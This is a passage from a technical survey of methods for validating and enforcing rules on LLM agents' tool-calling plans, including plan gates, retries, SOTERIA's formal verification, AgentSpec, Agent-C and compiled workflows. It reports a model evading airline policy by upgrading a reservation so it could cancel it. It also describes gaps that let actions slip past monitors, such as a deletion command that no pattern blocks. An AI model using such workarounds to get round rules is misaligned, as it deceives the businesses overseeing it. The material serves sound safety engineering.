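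Wei's reachability check requires a path to every step from some entry step (one that waits for nothing) and a path from every step to some exit step (one that nothing waits for). Every finite graph without cycles passes this check, because going backwards from any step eventually leads to an entry step and going forwards eventually leads to an exit step. The check therefore misses the useless second lookup. To catch it, the plan has to name its final step so that the validator can require a path from every other step to that one.

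A join sets when a step with several predecessors can run. An `all_of` join waits for all of them, while an `any_of` join needs only one to succeed. Suppose a plan can pay a supplier by bank transfer or by card, and the receipt step waits for either. In Wei's design, an `any_of` join starts both alternatives and skips whatever is unfinished once one succeeds, so the supplier may receive both payments. Wei therefore adds a check that steps with serious side effects never run speculatively in parallel. This check should catch the fault if someone has classified both payment tools correctly. If the plan used `all_of` instead, it would pass the check, and the executor would make both payments. Wei acknowledges that structural checks cannot detect a wrongly chosen join.

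They also miss an absent dependency. For example, a fifth tool, `check_duplicate`, could stop the run if someone has already paid the invoice. `pay` uses no value from this tool, so the planner has to state explicitly that `pay` must wait for it. If the planner omits this, the graph is still well formed, and an executor that runs independent steps in parallel may pay before the check finishes. Wei expects missing dependencies to surface at run time, because a step with incomplete input should produce output that fails that step's check. That may work for a step that analyses a file nobody has read yet, but here `pay` would return a normal payment number.

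### Two invoice plans at the gate

The four-step plan for invoice 1043 passes validation. All four tools exist. The lookup takes its supplier number from step s1, the payment takes values from s1 and s2, and the receipt takes values from s2 and s3, so every reference is to an earlier step. The tools in those earlier steps return every field the plan refers to.

On another day the model might write this:

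```json
[
  {"id": "s1", "tool": "read_invoice",
   "args": {"invoice_id": "1043"}},
  {"id": "s2", "tool": "find_supplier",
   "args": {"supplier_id": "$s1.supplier_id"}},
  {"id": "s3", "tool": "pay",
   "args": {"invoice_id": "1043", "account": "$s2.account",
            "amount": "$s1.total", "currency": "$s1.currency"}},
  {"id": "s4", "tool": "send_receipt",
   "args": {"to": "$s2.contact", "payment_id": "$s5.payment_id"}}
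]
```

The validator returns three errors:

```
s2: unknown tool find_supplier
    (registered: read_invoice, lookup_supplier, pay, send_receipt)
s3: read_invoice returns no field "total"
    (available: supplier_id, amount, currency)
s4: reference to s5, but only s1, s2 and s3 come earlier
```

The list of errors may be incomplete because the validator can check whether `$s2.account` exists only after identifying the tool that s2 calls. Validating a corrected plan may therefore reveal new errors.

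Without the gate, an executor running the steps in order would have read the invoice and then crashed at s2, doing no harm. But if the bad reference in s4 had been the only fault, the executor would have crashed after the payment.

The model can fix all three errors by changing three names. It can also remove the third error by deleting s4, which leaves a valid plan that never sends a receipt. In their repair prompt, Ozaki and Patel ask for minimal changes, but also for the smallest number of tasks that meets the request. The second instruction could lead a model to drop a receipt the clerk never mentioned. To prevent this, the gate needs a rule about content, such as "every payment has a receipt after it".

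### Values that do not exist yet

In the invoice plan, `$s1.amount` is a placeholder, which would fail the schema for `pay`. A plan validator can instead accept either a literal value that fits the schema or a reference to a result field of the right type. For a reference, it may be able to check only the type. If the schema for `read_invoice` declares `amount` as a number, the validator can establish that it will be a number, but not whether it will exceed 5,000.

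In KAIJU, a placeholder consists of the source step, the path to a field in its result, and optionally a text template to hold the value. The scheduler fills in the placeholder just before the call. If the model declares a reference but omits the matching dependency, the scheduler adds it. If the field is missing, the step fails immediately with an error that identifies the problem.

Liang and colleagues avoid most placeholders by keeping the data in a shared record. One of their plans generates 20 candidate molecules and then calls a tool that evaluates their chemical properties. The call has no arguments because the tool reads the molecules from the record. This gives a small model less to get wrong. But the plan no longer shows where a tool's input comes from, so validating it requires knowing which parts of the record each tool reads and writes.

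With either method, the runtime needs a second check once the real values are known. Suppose invoice 1043 turns out to be for 41,800 euros. The plan was valid, and so is the result of `read_invoice`, because an invoice may be for any amount. Only the finished call breaks a rule:

```
planned    pay(invoice_id="1043", account=$s2.account,
               amount=$s1.amount, currency=$s1.currency)
resolved   pay(invoice_id="1043", account="A-5521",
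               amount=41800.00, currency="EUR")
           → rejected: amount exceeds 5000
```

Wei's design checks each result before any later step may use it. This complements the check on the call by catching a malformed result at its source. Wei also calculates how much such checks help when they judge meaning as well as format, as when a second model decides whether an answer is right. If an output that passes is correct with probability p, independently at each step, all n outputs are correct with probability pⁿ. For four steps and p = 0.95, this is about 81%. The independence assumption is doubtful, since one misread invoice can cause errors in every later step.

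### What retries do

Suppose a model writes a valid plan in 80% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. With two retries, a run fails to obtain a valid plan only if all three attempts fail:

> 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

So 99.2% of runs obtain a valid plan, and runs average 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 attempts. If every attempt uses the same prompt, the accepted plans follow the model's distribution over plans, conditional on validity, just as accepted tool calls do when malformed ones are discarded.

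A valid plan can still be wrong for the task. Suppose three quarters of the 80% of plans that are valid are also correct. Then 60% of all plans are valid and correct, 20% are valid but wrong, and 20% are invalid.

| | Correct plan runs | Valid but wrong plan runs | Run halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, no retries | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Gate, two retries | 74.4% | 24.8% | 0.8% |

Retries help by giving runs that would have halted more chances to produce a valid plan. But a quarter of valid plans are wrong, so retries also raise the share of runs that execute a wrong plan from 20% to 24.8%. Retrying may be a bad choice for a payment agent, because a clerk can deal with a halted run more easily than with a wrong payment.

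The independence assumption is also optimistic, because success rates can vary widely between requests even when they average 80%. If half the requests always produce a valid plan and the other half do so 60% of the time, three attempts succeed in 96.8% of runs. If the model can never produce a valid plan for one request in five, perhaps because a tool's description is misleading, the rate stays at 80% however many times it retries. SPIN's default temperature is zero, where the same prompt tends to produce the same plan, so any improvement has to come from the feedback.

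Feedback changes the prompt and therefore the distribution of plans. Ozaki and Patel checked 141 plans per model under their basic prompt and again with help from the validator:

| Model | Valid plans, basic prompt | Valid plans, with validator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.5% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1% | 17.0% |
| Mistral Medium | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
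| Granite 4 Small | 94.3% | 100% |

Even one independent retry would have raised Mistral Small's rate to about 93.5%, but the rate did not change. The model either repeated its mistakes or made new ones while correcting them. gpt-oss-120b improved but still failed five times out of six, so a strict gate would have halted most of its runs. Developers should measure how their model responds to its errors before relying on the 99.2% figure.

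Liang and colleagues' results show that a plan can be valid without being correct. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 3-4B wrote plans in the required format for 74.0% of 127 test requests, but only 8.5% of those plans had the same tools in the same order as the reference plan. After training on example plans, all three models tested used the required format every time, and between 92.9% and 96.1% of their plans matched the reference sequence. On tool sequences absent from the training data, the match rate fell to between 45.2% and 54.8%.

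Exact matching is a strict measure, since some requests may have more than one good plan. The format score is more lenient than Liang and colleagues' gate because it checks only that the plan is a list of steps with the required fields, while the gate also checks tool names, arguments and order. The drop on unfamiliar sequences is still too large to ignore, and a structural gate cannot detect a well-formed plan for the wrong workflow.

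### The guarantee and its limits

Validating the whole plan before any tool runs guarantees that an invalid plan causes no tool side effects. In Liang and colleagues' system, for example, a rejected plan cannot alter the shared record of molecules. The guarantee holds if the validator implements its checks correctly, the executor runs only plans that have passed validation, and the model cannot call tools while planning. It covers only faults that the validator tests for, and it ends when the first step of an accepted plan runs.

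The gate provides no rollback. If an accepted plan pays three invoices and the third payment fails, the first two suppliers already have their money. Software can sometimes compensate for an earlier step, for example by requesting a refund, but the supplier may refuse. If the bank's server times out during step 3, the runtime has no record of whether the payment went through. Calling `pay` again is safe only if the bank recognizes the second request as a duplicate, which is why Wei recommends unique request numbers for steps with side effects.

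The gate also doesn't ensure that the executor follows the plan. Each SPIN step is a task written in prose, and the agent assigned to it runs its own loop to decide which tools to call. In Ozaki and Patel's baseline, runs averaged 4.07 tasks but 11.81 tool calls, so even a perfect check on the tasks would leave most details of the calls undetermined. SPIN also stops partway through a plan when a second model judges that the steps so far can answer the user's question. The complete system, with validation and early stopping, reduced the tasks executed over 261 scenarios from 1,061 to 623, while the share judged accomplished rose from 63.8% to 70.6%. Early stopping makes sense when the goal is an answer, but it could end the invoice agent's run after the payment and leave out the receipt. Ozaki and Patel suspect that it can remove steps that would have verified the work.

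KAIJU departs from its first plan by design. In one test, Guerin and Guerin asked it to inspect a computer, including a search for known vulnerabilities in its operating system's kernel. The first plan contained one step, but the model reviewed the results three times and added steps until the run had made ten tool calls. Checking only the original plan would have covered at most one of those calls. KAIJU therefore also authorizes each call just before it runs.

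A fixed plan cannot respond to facts the agent learns during the run. If the invoice is marked "already paid", an agent following the four-step plan still pays it. A planner can try to include a condition. In one of Ozaki and Patel's examples, the last step of a chiller maintenance plan creates a work order "if recommended" by the previous step. But the condition is written in prose, so the validator cannot check it and the agent has to interpret it. Wei concedes that a fixed graph does not suit open-ended research or a request such as "Investigate the outage and fix whatever is broken", where each finding determines the next step.

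### Halting, repairing and replanning

When a step of an accepted plan fails, the runtime can end the run, repair that step, or ask for a new plan.

| Response | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The run ends and a person receives the trace | Someone has to work out what has already happened and finish the job |
| Local repair | The runtime retries the step, or a model changes or replaces it | Few model calls, but a repeated call may repeat its effects, and a replacement may change the task |
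| Replan | A model writes a new plan for the remaining work | A full planning call and another pass through the gate, while earlier effects remain |

Liang and colleagues' system returns execution errors to the planner for a new plan and halts with a failure report once it reaches its retry limit. Wei requires the runtime to try the least disruptive response first: retry the step, then adjust its configuration, and only then replan. This prevents an agent from rewriting its plan after every network error. The drawback is that faults only a new plan can fix, such as a wrong join, still go through the earlier stages first.

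Limits on each step make a plan's longest possible running time predictable. Four steps with a 30-second timeout and two retries each take at most 4 × 3 × 30 = 360 seconds, not counting time waiting for human approval or new plans. But Wei estimates that a minimal version of the whole design would need 3,300 to 6,500 lines of code, compared with 300 to 500 for a simple agent loop. Nobody has tested this estimate by building the design.

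Local repair can defeat the purpose of a plan gate. When a step fails in KAIJU, a model looks at the error and nearby results, then proposes retrying with different arguments, using a different tool, or skipping the step. If `lookup_supplier` is unavailable, the model might propose taking the account number from the invoice instead. That step is structurally valid, but it removes the protection the lookup provided. A replacement step therefore needs to pass the same checks as the original plan, including any rule about where the account number comes from.

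Replanning carries a similar risk. Suppose the payment succeeds but `send_receipt` fails, and the planner receives only the original request and the error. It may well produce the same four-step plan with a different way to send the receipt. The gate accepts this plan because it is valid and contains exactly one payment, and the executor pays invoice 1043 again. To prevent the double payment, the planner needs the trace so far, and the gate has to check the new plan together with the calls already made. The correct new plan has one step, which sends a receipt for payment P-9. Wei gives every new plan a version number and forbids changes within a version, so an auditor can at least tell which plan led to which payment.

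## Verifying a plan against rules on order, conditions and data

A structural gate accepts an invoice plan that never sends a receipt, one that pays without checking for an earlier payment, and one that takes the account number from the invoice. To reject these plans, the validator needs a specification of what each tool does and which calls must come before or after others. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) describes a system from Princeton University and the software company Snowflake that tries to prove, before any tool runs, that every path through a plan obeys such rules. The system also checks each call during the run, and this second check prevented most of the violations in the paper's tests.

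### Contracts for tools and rules for traces

A tool's contract consists of a precondition, which the arguments must satisfy before the call, and a postcondition, which the result should satisfy. For a bank transfer, the precondition might limit the amount to 5,000 euros and forbid a transfer from an account to itself, and the postcondition might be that the result includes a payment number. Unlike a JSON Schema, a precondition can compare two arguments.

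A contract covers one call. For rules that connect calls, He and colleagues write policy specifications, which are logical formulas over the whole trace. Most of them require that every call of one kind have a partner with certain properties. For the invoice agent, three such rules might be:

```
for every pay p there is a check_duplicate d with
    d before p,  d.invoice_id = p.invoice_id,  d.result = "unpaid"

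for every pay p there is a lookup_supplier l with
    l before p,  l.result.account = p.account

for every pay p there is a send_receipt s with
    p before s,  s.payment_id = p.result.payment_id
```

The first rule catches the missing duplicate check, the second the account copied from the invoice, and the third the missing receipt.

A rule can also require that one value derive from another. In SOTERIA's example, a refund amount has to depend on an earlier lookup of the same reservation. To check this, the verifier records which tools' results went into the current value of each variable. This is a weak requirement, because a refund of ten times the correct amount would also pass if it was calculated from the lookup. The record also doesn't distinguish between two calls to the same tool. If an agent read invoices 1042 and 1043 and paid the second with the amount of the first, it would still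 satisfy a derivation rule. A rule that the amount must equal the one on invoice 1043 would catch both kinds of error.

A language model drafts SOTERIA's rules from the policy document and the tool descriptions. A person then corrects them and goes through the policy clause by clause to find missing rules. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks in the evaluation and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

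### A cancellation plan with a missing check

In SOTERIA, a plan is a graph of states connected by transitions. A transition performs at most one action, such as a tool call, and may have a guard, which is a condition on values the plan has already collected. Guards are written in code rather than prose, so the verifier can analyze them. Every path ends either in an accepting state, where the task is complete, or in a halting state, where the plan can't safely continue.

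He and colleagues illustrate the method with the request "Cancel reservation RES123". In their simplified policy, the airline permits cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, and the agent must first verify that the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. The model writes this plan:

| State | What happens there | What the verifier adds to its knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Fetch the reservation | `resv` satisfies the lookup's postcondition |
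| CHECK_AGE | Compute the hours since booking | `hrs` satisfies that tool's postcondition |
| CHECK_RULES | Go to DO_CANCEL if `hrs` is at most 24, otherwise to NOT_PERMITTED | `hrs ≤ 24` on one branch, `hrs > 24` on the other |
| DO_CANCEL | Cancel the reservation, then go to DONE | The result satisfies the cancellation's postcondition |

The plan is well formed. All its tools exist, each value comes from an earlier step, and every state lies on a path to an end state.

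The verifier doesn't try out particular values of `hrs`. It carries a symbolic state along each path, a formula Σ that describes every combination of values the variables could have at that point. Following a transition from state s adds two facts to the formula:

> Σ(next state) = Σ(s) and guard and effect of the action

If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". It then has to prove three kinds of statement:

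- **Contracts.** At each call, Σ and the guard together imply the tool's precondition.
- **Progress.** Some combination of values can reach each state, and at least one guard is always true there. The cancellation plan passes because `hrs` is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the second guard were `hrs > 48`, a booking made 30 hours ago would leave the plan stuck.
- **Policy.** At every end state, the calls made on the way there satisfy all the rules.

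For the policy proofs, the verifier keeps an imaginary log of calls for each tool that a rule mentions. When the cancellation plan reaches DONE, the cancellation log has one entry and the log of checks for flown flights is empty. The rule requires an earlier check on the same reservation with the result "true", so the proof fails. Dafny, a program verifier that passes these statements to an automated logic solver, reports the failure. SOTERIA then sends the model the rule that the plan broke, and the model writes a new plan before any tool has run.

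The repaired plan has to add the missing call and branch on its result. If it cancels regardless of the result, the verifier finds a path on which the result is "false" and rejects the plan again. Similarly, the first invoice rule would require a plan to handle the case where someone has already paid, which the fixed four-step plan ignored.

Long plans are harder to get right, so SOTERIA lets the model combine sub-plans from a library, such as one for cancelling and one for refunding. The verifier proves each sub-plan separately and afterwards uses only its contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, using sub-plans reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8. With eight retries, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 when the model wrote each plan in one piece.

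### Follow-up duties and other ways to enforce rules

The receipt rule is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only stop a run cannot enforce it. A verifier can check the rule on a plan because SOTERIA rejects plans with cycles. Every path therefore ends, and at each end the verifier can check whether a receipt follows the payment. A plan that halts when the bank reports a payment as "pending" would fail this check unless it sends the receipt first. The ban on cycles also rules out instructions such as "try again until the server answers". The proof covers the plan and not the run, so SOTERIA checks for unfinished duties again when the run ends.

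Other systems enforce rules without a verified plan. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) attaches rules to an agent's loop. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to test and a response, which can stop the agent, ask the user, have the model reconsider, or run a different action. A rule can also fire when the agent signals that it has finished, so AgentSpec could call `send_receipt` itself. A monitor that can only stop the agent could not do this, although the inserted call can fail like any other.

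Agent-C, presented by Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, intervenes while the model is writing the call. It expresses rules in a small language with terms such as Before, After and Exists. When the model proposes a call, a solver checks whether the trace would still satisfy the rules with that call added. If not, Agent-C discards the call and samples another. With open models it can back up to an earlier point in the text, but with models behind a provider's interface it has to request the whole call again. Its rules can also query the tools' databases for facts that the trace might not contain. For example, one rule lets an agent open an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the database lists that customer as the owner.

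A fourth approach, model checking, explores every reachable state of a finite model of the plan. Dantas and colleagues describe work by Ramani and colleagues in which GPT-5 translated prose plans into such models. The method identified whether plans conformed to their rules with an F1 score of 96.3%, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, but nobody verified that the translated models meant the same as the original plans. SOTERIA avoids this translation step by having the language model write the plan in a formal language.

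| Approach | Form of a rule | When it applies | If a follow-up duty is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTERIA | A contract or a formula over the trace | On the plan, at each call and at the end | The verifier rejects the plan, and a final check reports any duty left open in the run |
| AgentSpec | An event, a condition in code and a response | Before an action, after a change of state and at the end | A rule can insert the missing call |
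| Agent-C | A formula over the trace and the tools' data | While the model writes each call and at the end | The run ends with an error |
| Model checking | A formula in temporal logic | On a finite model of the plan | The checker finds a path without the step |

### Success, conformance and cost

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks: 50 from a simulated airline's customer service, 114 from a simulated online shop, and 43 involving files, documents and a terminal from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks. They used four models at temperature zero, with one attempt per task. They compared SOTERIA with four baselines. In one, the only guardrail was the written policy in the prompt. NeMo Guardrails used a language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts checked formal rules during the run.

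A task counts as a success if the agent completes it and breaks no rule. SOTERIA broke no rule in any task, so its completion and success rates are the same.

| Benchmark | Model | Completed without guardrails | Success, best baseline | Success, SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
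| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

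SOTERIA has the highest success rate in every row, but on Toolathlon it made two models complete fewer tasks. Opus completed 13 of 43 without guardrails and 8 with SOTERIA, and Haiku went from 7 to 4. The success rates still rose because most of the tasks completed without guardrails involved a violation. Whether preventing violations is worth completing fewer tasks depends on the rule. Skipping the required read-back of a finished file is a minor fault if the file is correct, while cancelling a ticket the passenger has already used costs the airline money.

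The gain with Opus in the shop is the most striking, and it probably comes more from guidance than from blocking. Without guardrails, Opus often looked up the customer, the order and the product, then passed the customer to a human agent. It made the expected change in 57% of the tasks that called for one. With SOTERIA, the plan specified which change to make, and Opus always made one.

SOTERIA's advantage on the airline tasks appears smaller in repeated runs. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, SOTERIA succeeded in 50.8% of tasks on average, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlap. AgentSpec's average conformance, the share of tasks without a violation, was 91.2%.

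SOTERIA writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which makes customer service more expensive. With Opus, an airline task cost 80 cents instead of 32. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost fell from 97 cents to 43. Part of this saving may come from tasks that Opus no longer completed.

### What brought the violations to zero

To separate the effects of SOTERIA's parts, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks.

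| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With the runtime monitor as well | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Plan verification alone prevented three violations with each model. Even this small effect may be due to chance, since the number of violations without guardrails had a standard deviation of 4.2 across the five repeated runs. Verification had so little effect partly because the model executing the plan didn't have to follow it. SOTERIA shows this model the remaining steps as a flowchart but lets it call any tool.

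Unverified plans also contributed to the violations. If no plan passes within the retry limit, SOTERIA runs the one that satisfies the most checks, so this mode does not block every plan that fails verification. Sub-plans reduced the number of GPT-5.4-mini's plans that never passed from 22 of 60 to 3 of 68, yet 12 violations remained in the ablation. These figures come from separate tests, but they suggest departures from the plan caused most of the remaining violations.

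SOTERIA has a stricter mode that runs only fully verified plans and blocks every call the plan doesn't allow at that point. If a customer asks to see a second reservation during a cancellation, this mode blocks the lookup, even though it is harmless. The experiments used the looser mode, so they don't show how many tasks the stricter mode would complete. They also don't show how much the plan adds to the monitor, because none of them ran the monitor without a plan.

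The 100% conformance shows that the monitor works as designed, but it isn't independent evidence that the agent followed the airline's policy. The evaluation counts a task as conformant if its trace breaks none of the written rules, and the monitor enforces those same rules. A monitor that blocks every call without its required predecessor will score 100% on rules of that type by construction.

The score is more informative for follow-up duties, because the monitor can't force an agent to carry them out. On Toolathlon, agents using SOTERIA read back every file they had written, as the rules required. But Gemini made 62 writes under SOTERIA, compared with 281 without guardrails, so it had fewer required read-backs to miss.

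The comparison with AgentSpec also depends on how the rules were written. He and colleagues translated their rules into AgentSpec's format, and the agents still broke some of them. But Wang and colleagues let an AgentSpec condition be any Python function of the request and the trajectory so far, so in principle AgentSpec could run the same check as SOTERIA's monitor before each call. Some of the difference may therefore come from the translation rather than from AgentSpec.

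### Errors in the rules

SOTERIA uses the same formulas to verify plans, block calls and score runs. If a formula wrongly permits an action, that action passes all three checks and no violation appears in the results.

For example, the airline's compensation policy grants 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one. The formula for this rule, as He and colleagues print it, accepts either amount, and a separate rule only requires that the flight be cancelled or delayed. An agent could therefore give three passengers 300 dollars for a delay, when the policy allows 150, and still be fully conformant.

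Two rules that are each correct can also leave a gap between them. In a test without guardrails, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. GPT-5.4-mini upgraded one to business class, which makes a reservation eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Yet their printed rules would allow it if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and confirmed that the passenger hadn't flown. No rule checks how the reservation came to be in business class. The benchmark's evaluator, which checks the final state of the database, gave the original run full credit.

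Two teams can also formalize similar policies differently. In the shop policy that Kamath and colleagues used, a refund must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Their test customer pays by credit card and asks for a refund to PayPal, which their rule blocks by querying the order's payment record. SOTERIA's rule for returns, written for a later version of the benchmark, accepts any payment method in the customer's profile, which would presumably include the PayPal account. As printed, it also accepts any other payment method once the agent has looked up the order, which another rule already requires before every return. Kamath and colleagues' rule accepts any identifier that contains "gift_card" without checking that the customer owns the card.

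Reviewing results helps find such errors. He and colleagues report correcting wrongly encoded rules and adding missing ones while auditing their results, without saying how many. Fixing rules this way is good practice for a company that maintains an agent, but it means that the evaluation tasks also helped to debug the rules. New tasks would probably expose further gaps.

Having a language model write the rules is riskier. Dantas and colleagues cite Planetarium, a benchmark for translating task descriptions into a formal planning language. 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were syntactically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning, compared with 34.2% for the best fine-tuned model. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do much better. Still, a developer can't tell whether a rule is correct by checking its syntax. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for a household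 robot, 95.56% of the tasks the rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules missed 29% of the dangerous tasks.

### Tools, commands and solvers

Even with perfect rules, the proof holds only if the tools behave as their contracts say, because the verifier doesn't examine the tools' code. SOTERIA compares each result with the postcondition and aborts the run if they don't match. This would catch a cancellation tool that returns a reservation still marked as active, but only after the call has had its effect. It can't catch an effect that the result doesn't show, such as a fee charged to the customer.

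A fact can also change after the agent has checked it. The cancellation rule requires an earlier check for flown flights but doesn't limit how old that check can be, so if the customer confirms an hour later, the flight may have left. Marron avoids this problem for payment approvals by consulting only the runtime's own log. This works because an approval is an event in the log, whereas a departure happens outside it.

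The monitor also has to identify what each call does. Toolathlon gives the agent a tool that runs terminal commands, and one of SOTERIA's rules blocks commands containing `rm -rf` or any of three similar patterns. The command `find reports -delete` also erases files but matches none of these patterns, so the rule doesn't block it. Rules are much easier to write for a tool with a single purpose, such as `delete_file`.

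Finally, the solver may not finish, because Dafny's logic is so expressive that no method can decide every statement in it. He and colleagues stop the solver after ten seconds per state. A timeout leaves the rule unproved, so it doesn't make the solver accept a faulty plan. In the strict mode the plan can't run, while in the looser mode the monitor has to catch any violation. Marron describes a tool called SUNDEW that instead limits the length of texts and lists so that the solver can reach a definite answer, either an input that causes the error or a proof that no small input does. If SUNDEW considered lists of up to five invoices, it would miss a fault that appears only when an agent pays fifty at once.

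## Fixing the sequence in code and replaying it from a record

In SOTERIA, the model that carried out a verified plan could still depart from it. Having an ordinary program make the tool calls can prevent this, because the model no longer chooses the steps. Developers call such an agent deterministic, but they also use the word when an agent happens to repeat its calls on a rerun, and when software reconstructs an old run from its log.

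| What people call deterministic | What it establishes for invoice 1043 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code fixes the sequence | Every run follows the program's steps in the program's order | Values that a model supplies, the tools' results, and whether the program is right |
| A rerun produces the same calls | The runs compared so far agreed | What the next run will do |
| A replay returns recorded outputs | The log is complete enough to reconstruct that one run | What the model would do now, and what has changed at the bank |

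A tester has to measure agreement between reruns, whereas the other two properties come from how the system is built. Those two properties can hold fully even when the agent pays the wrong amount.

### Sequences written by an expert

A program for the invoice task can be very short:

```python
def pay_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice  = read_invoice(invoice_id)
    supplier = lookup_supplier(invoice.supplier_id)
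    payment  = pay(invoice_id, supplier.account,
                   invoice.amount, invoice.currency)
    send_receipt(supplier.contact, payment.payment_id)
```

Unless a call fails, every run makes these four calls in this order. If invoices arrive as scanned letters, `read_invoice` may need a language model to find the amount. The control flow is then still fixed, but the amount passed to `pay` can vary between runs.

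*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at Alibaba. An expert writes the procedure as source code, and the code gives the model limited tasks, such as interpreting an error log. One of these programs diagnoses servers that have run out of memory. It uses the `jmap` command, which briefly freezes the software on the server, so the program first checks that the server no longer receives customer traffic and stops if it does. Before the company added this check, about six diagnoses a quarter froze a server that customers were using; afterwards, none did. These are Alibaba's own figures, but the effect is plausible because the model cannot bypass the check.

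The benefit extends only to rules written into the code. Qiu and colleagues report that on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel itineraries, their program broke commonsense rules, such as never visiting the same restaurant twice, 11 times, compared with 275 times for ATLAS, a system of cooperating agents. Their program concentrated on these rules. It did worse than ATLAS on the traveller's explicit requirements, such as a budget, with 336 violations to 265. Overall, 35.56% of its itineraries met every requirement, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS.

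The size of the improvement is doubtful because the figures conflict. Only 54.44% of the program's 1,000 itineraries passed all the commonsense checks, so more than 450 must have contained at least one violation, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 11 violations.

### Sequences compiled by a model

A model can also write the program. In *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a model turns a workflow specification into code once, before the first real request. The code then goes through four checks: a security scan, a syntax and type check, a trial run on test cases, and a comparison of its outputs with known correct answers. If a check fails, the model tries again with the error message. After deployment, ordinary code selects the tools, follows the branches and handles retries.

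Compilation saves money on repetitive work. On function-calling tasks, compilation used 9,600 tokens, while asking the model directly used 552 tokens per request, so compilation uses fewer tokens overall after about 17 requests (9,600 / 552 ≈ 17.4).

Of 400 such tasks, 384 compiled successfully. The other 16 produced programs that ran without errors but returned wrong values. Comparing their outputs with known answers caught these programs, which would otherwise have been deployed and returned the same wrong values on every run. Trooskens and colleagues report that all deployed programs worked, but this is largely because only programs whose outputs had matched the known answers were deployed, so it is weak evidence about how they handle untested inputs.

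Suppose the model that compiles the invoice program writes `"EUR"` in place of `invoice.currency`. The program then pays every dollar invoice in euros on every run. If 5% of invoices are in dollars, a test on 20 randomly chosen invoices has roughly a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including none of them and missing the fault. The program would then pay about 50 of the next 1,000 invoices in the wrong currency. Unlike an agent's occasional random mistakes, this fault can be fixed for all future payments with one correction once someone notices it.

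Some steps need a model at run time. In a test on 5,680 invoices, programs that searched the text for fixed patterns extracted only 20.3% of key fields (such as the invoice number and total) correctly. When the compiled program called a model for the extraction, the figure rose to 80.0%, the same as when a model handled the whole task. One key field in five was still wrong even though the sequence of steps was fixed.

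### Checking a compiled workflow against its source

The company may have no known answers, only written instructions for its staff. It then has to check whether the compiled version means the same as those instructions. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTIC, a compiler that tries to do this. ARTIC turns the instructions into steps that each declare which data they read and write. A Python program runs the steps in order and chooses the branches, but a model does the work inside most steps, so its output can still determine which branch the program takes.

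ARTIC checks the compiled workflow in three ways:

- **Static checks.** Ordinary code verifies that every piece of data a step reads is available on all paths leading to it. If the invoice workflow looked up the supplier only for amounts above 1,000 euros, this check would find that `pay` lacks an account on the other path.
- **Local comparisons.** The compiler breaks the claim "the workflow matches the instructions" into smaller claims about neighbouring steps, and a model judges each one.
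- **Dry runs.** The compiler extracts the conditions that matter and constructs cases in which changing one condition changes the outcome. Models then simulate the original instructions and the compiled workflow separately, and the compiler looks for cases where the two disagree.

In one example, hospital instructions allowed patient referrals only from certain people, but the compiled workflow checked only that a referral existed. A dry run with a referral from an unauthorized person exposed the mismatch, which the compiler then received as feedback. The same method would catch the hard-coded euro if one of the cases involved a dollar invoice, but the compiler may not construct such a case if the instructions never mention currency.

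Apart from the static checks, all of this relies on a model's judgement, so it is a form of testing rather than a proof. The faithfulness checks do seem to help, since a version of ARTIC without them performed 16 percentage points worse. Across 488 tasks in 11 fields of work, compiled workflows raised the average success rate from 62% to 85% with one model, from 46% to 82% with a second and from 60% to 85% with a third. The compiled workflow succeeded in all ten repeated runs on about 72% of 25 medical cases, compared with 16% for the written instructions.

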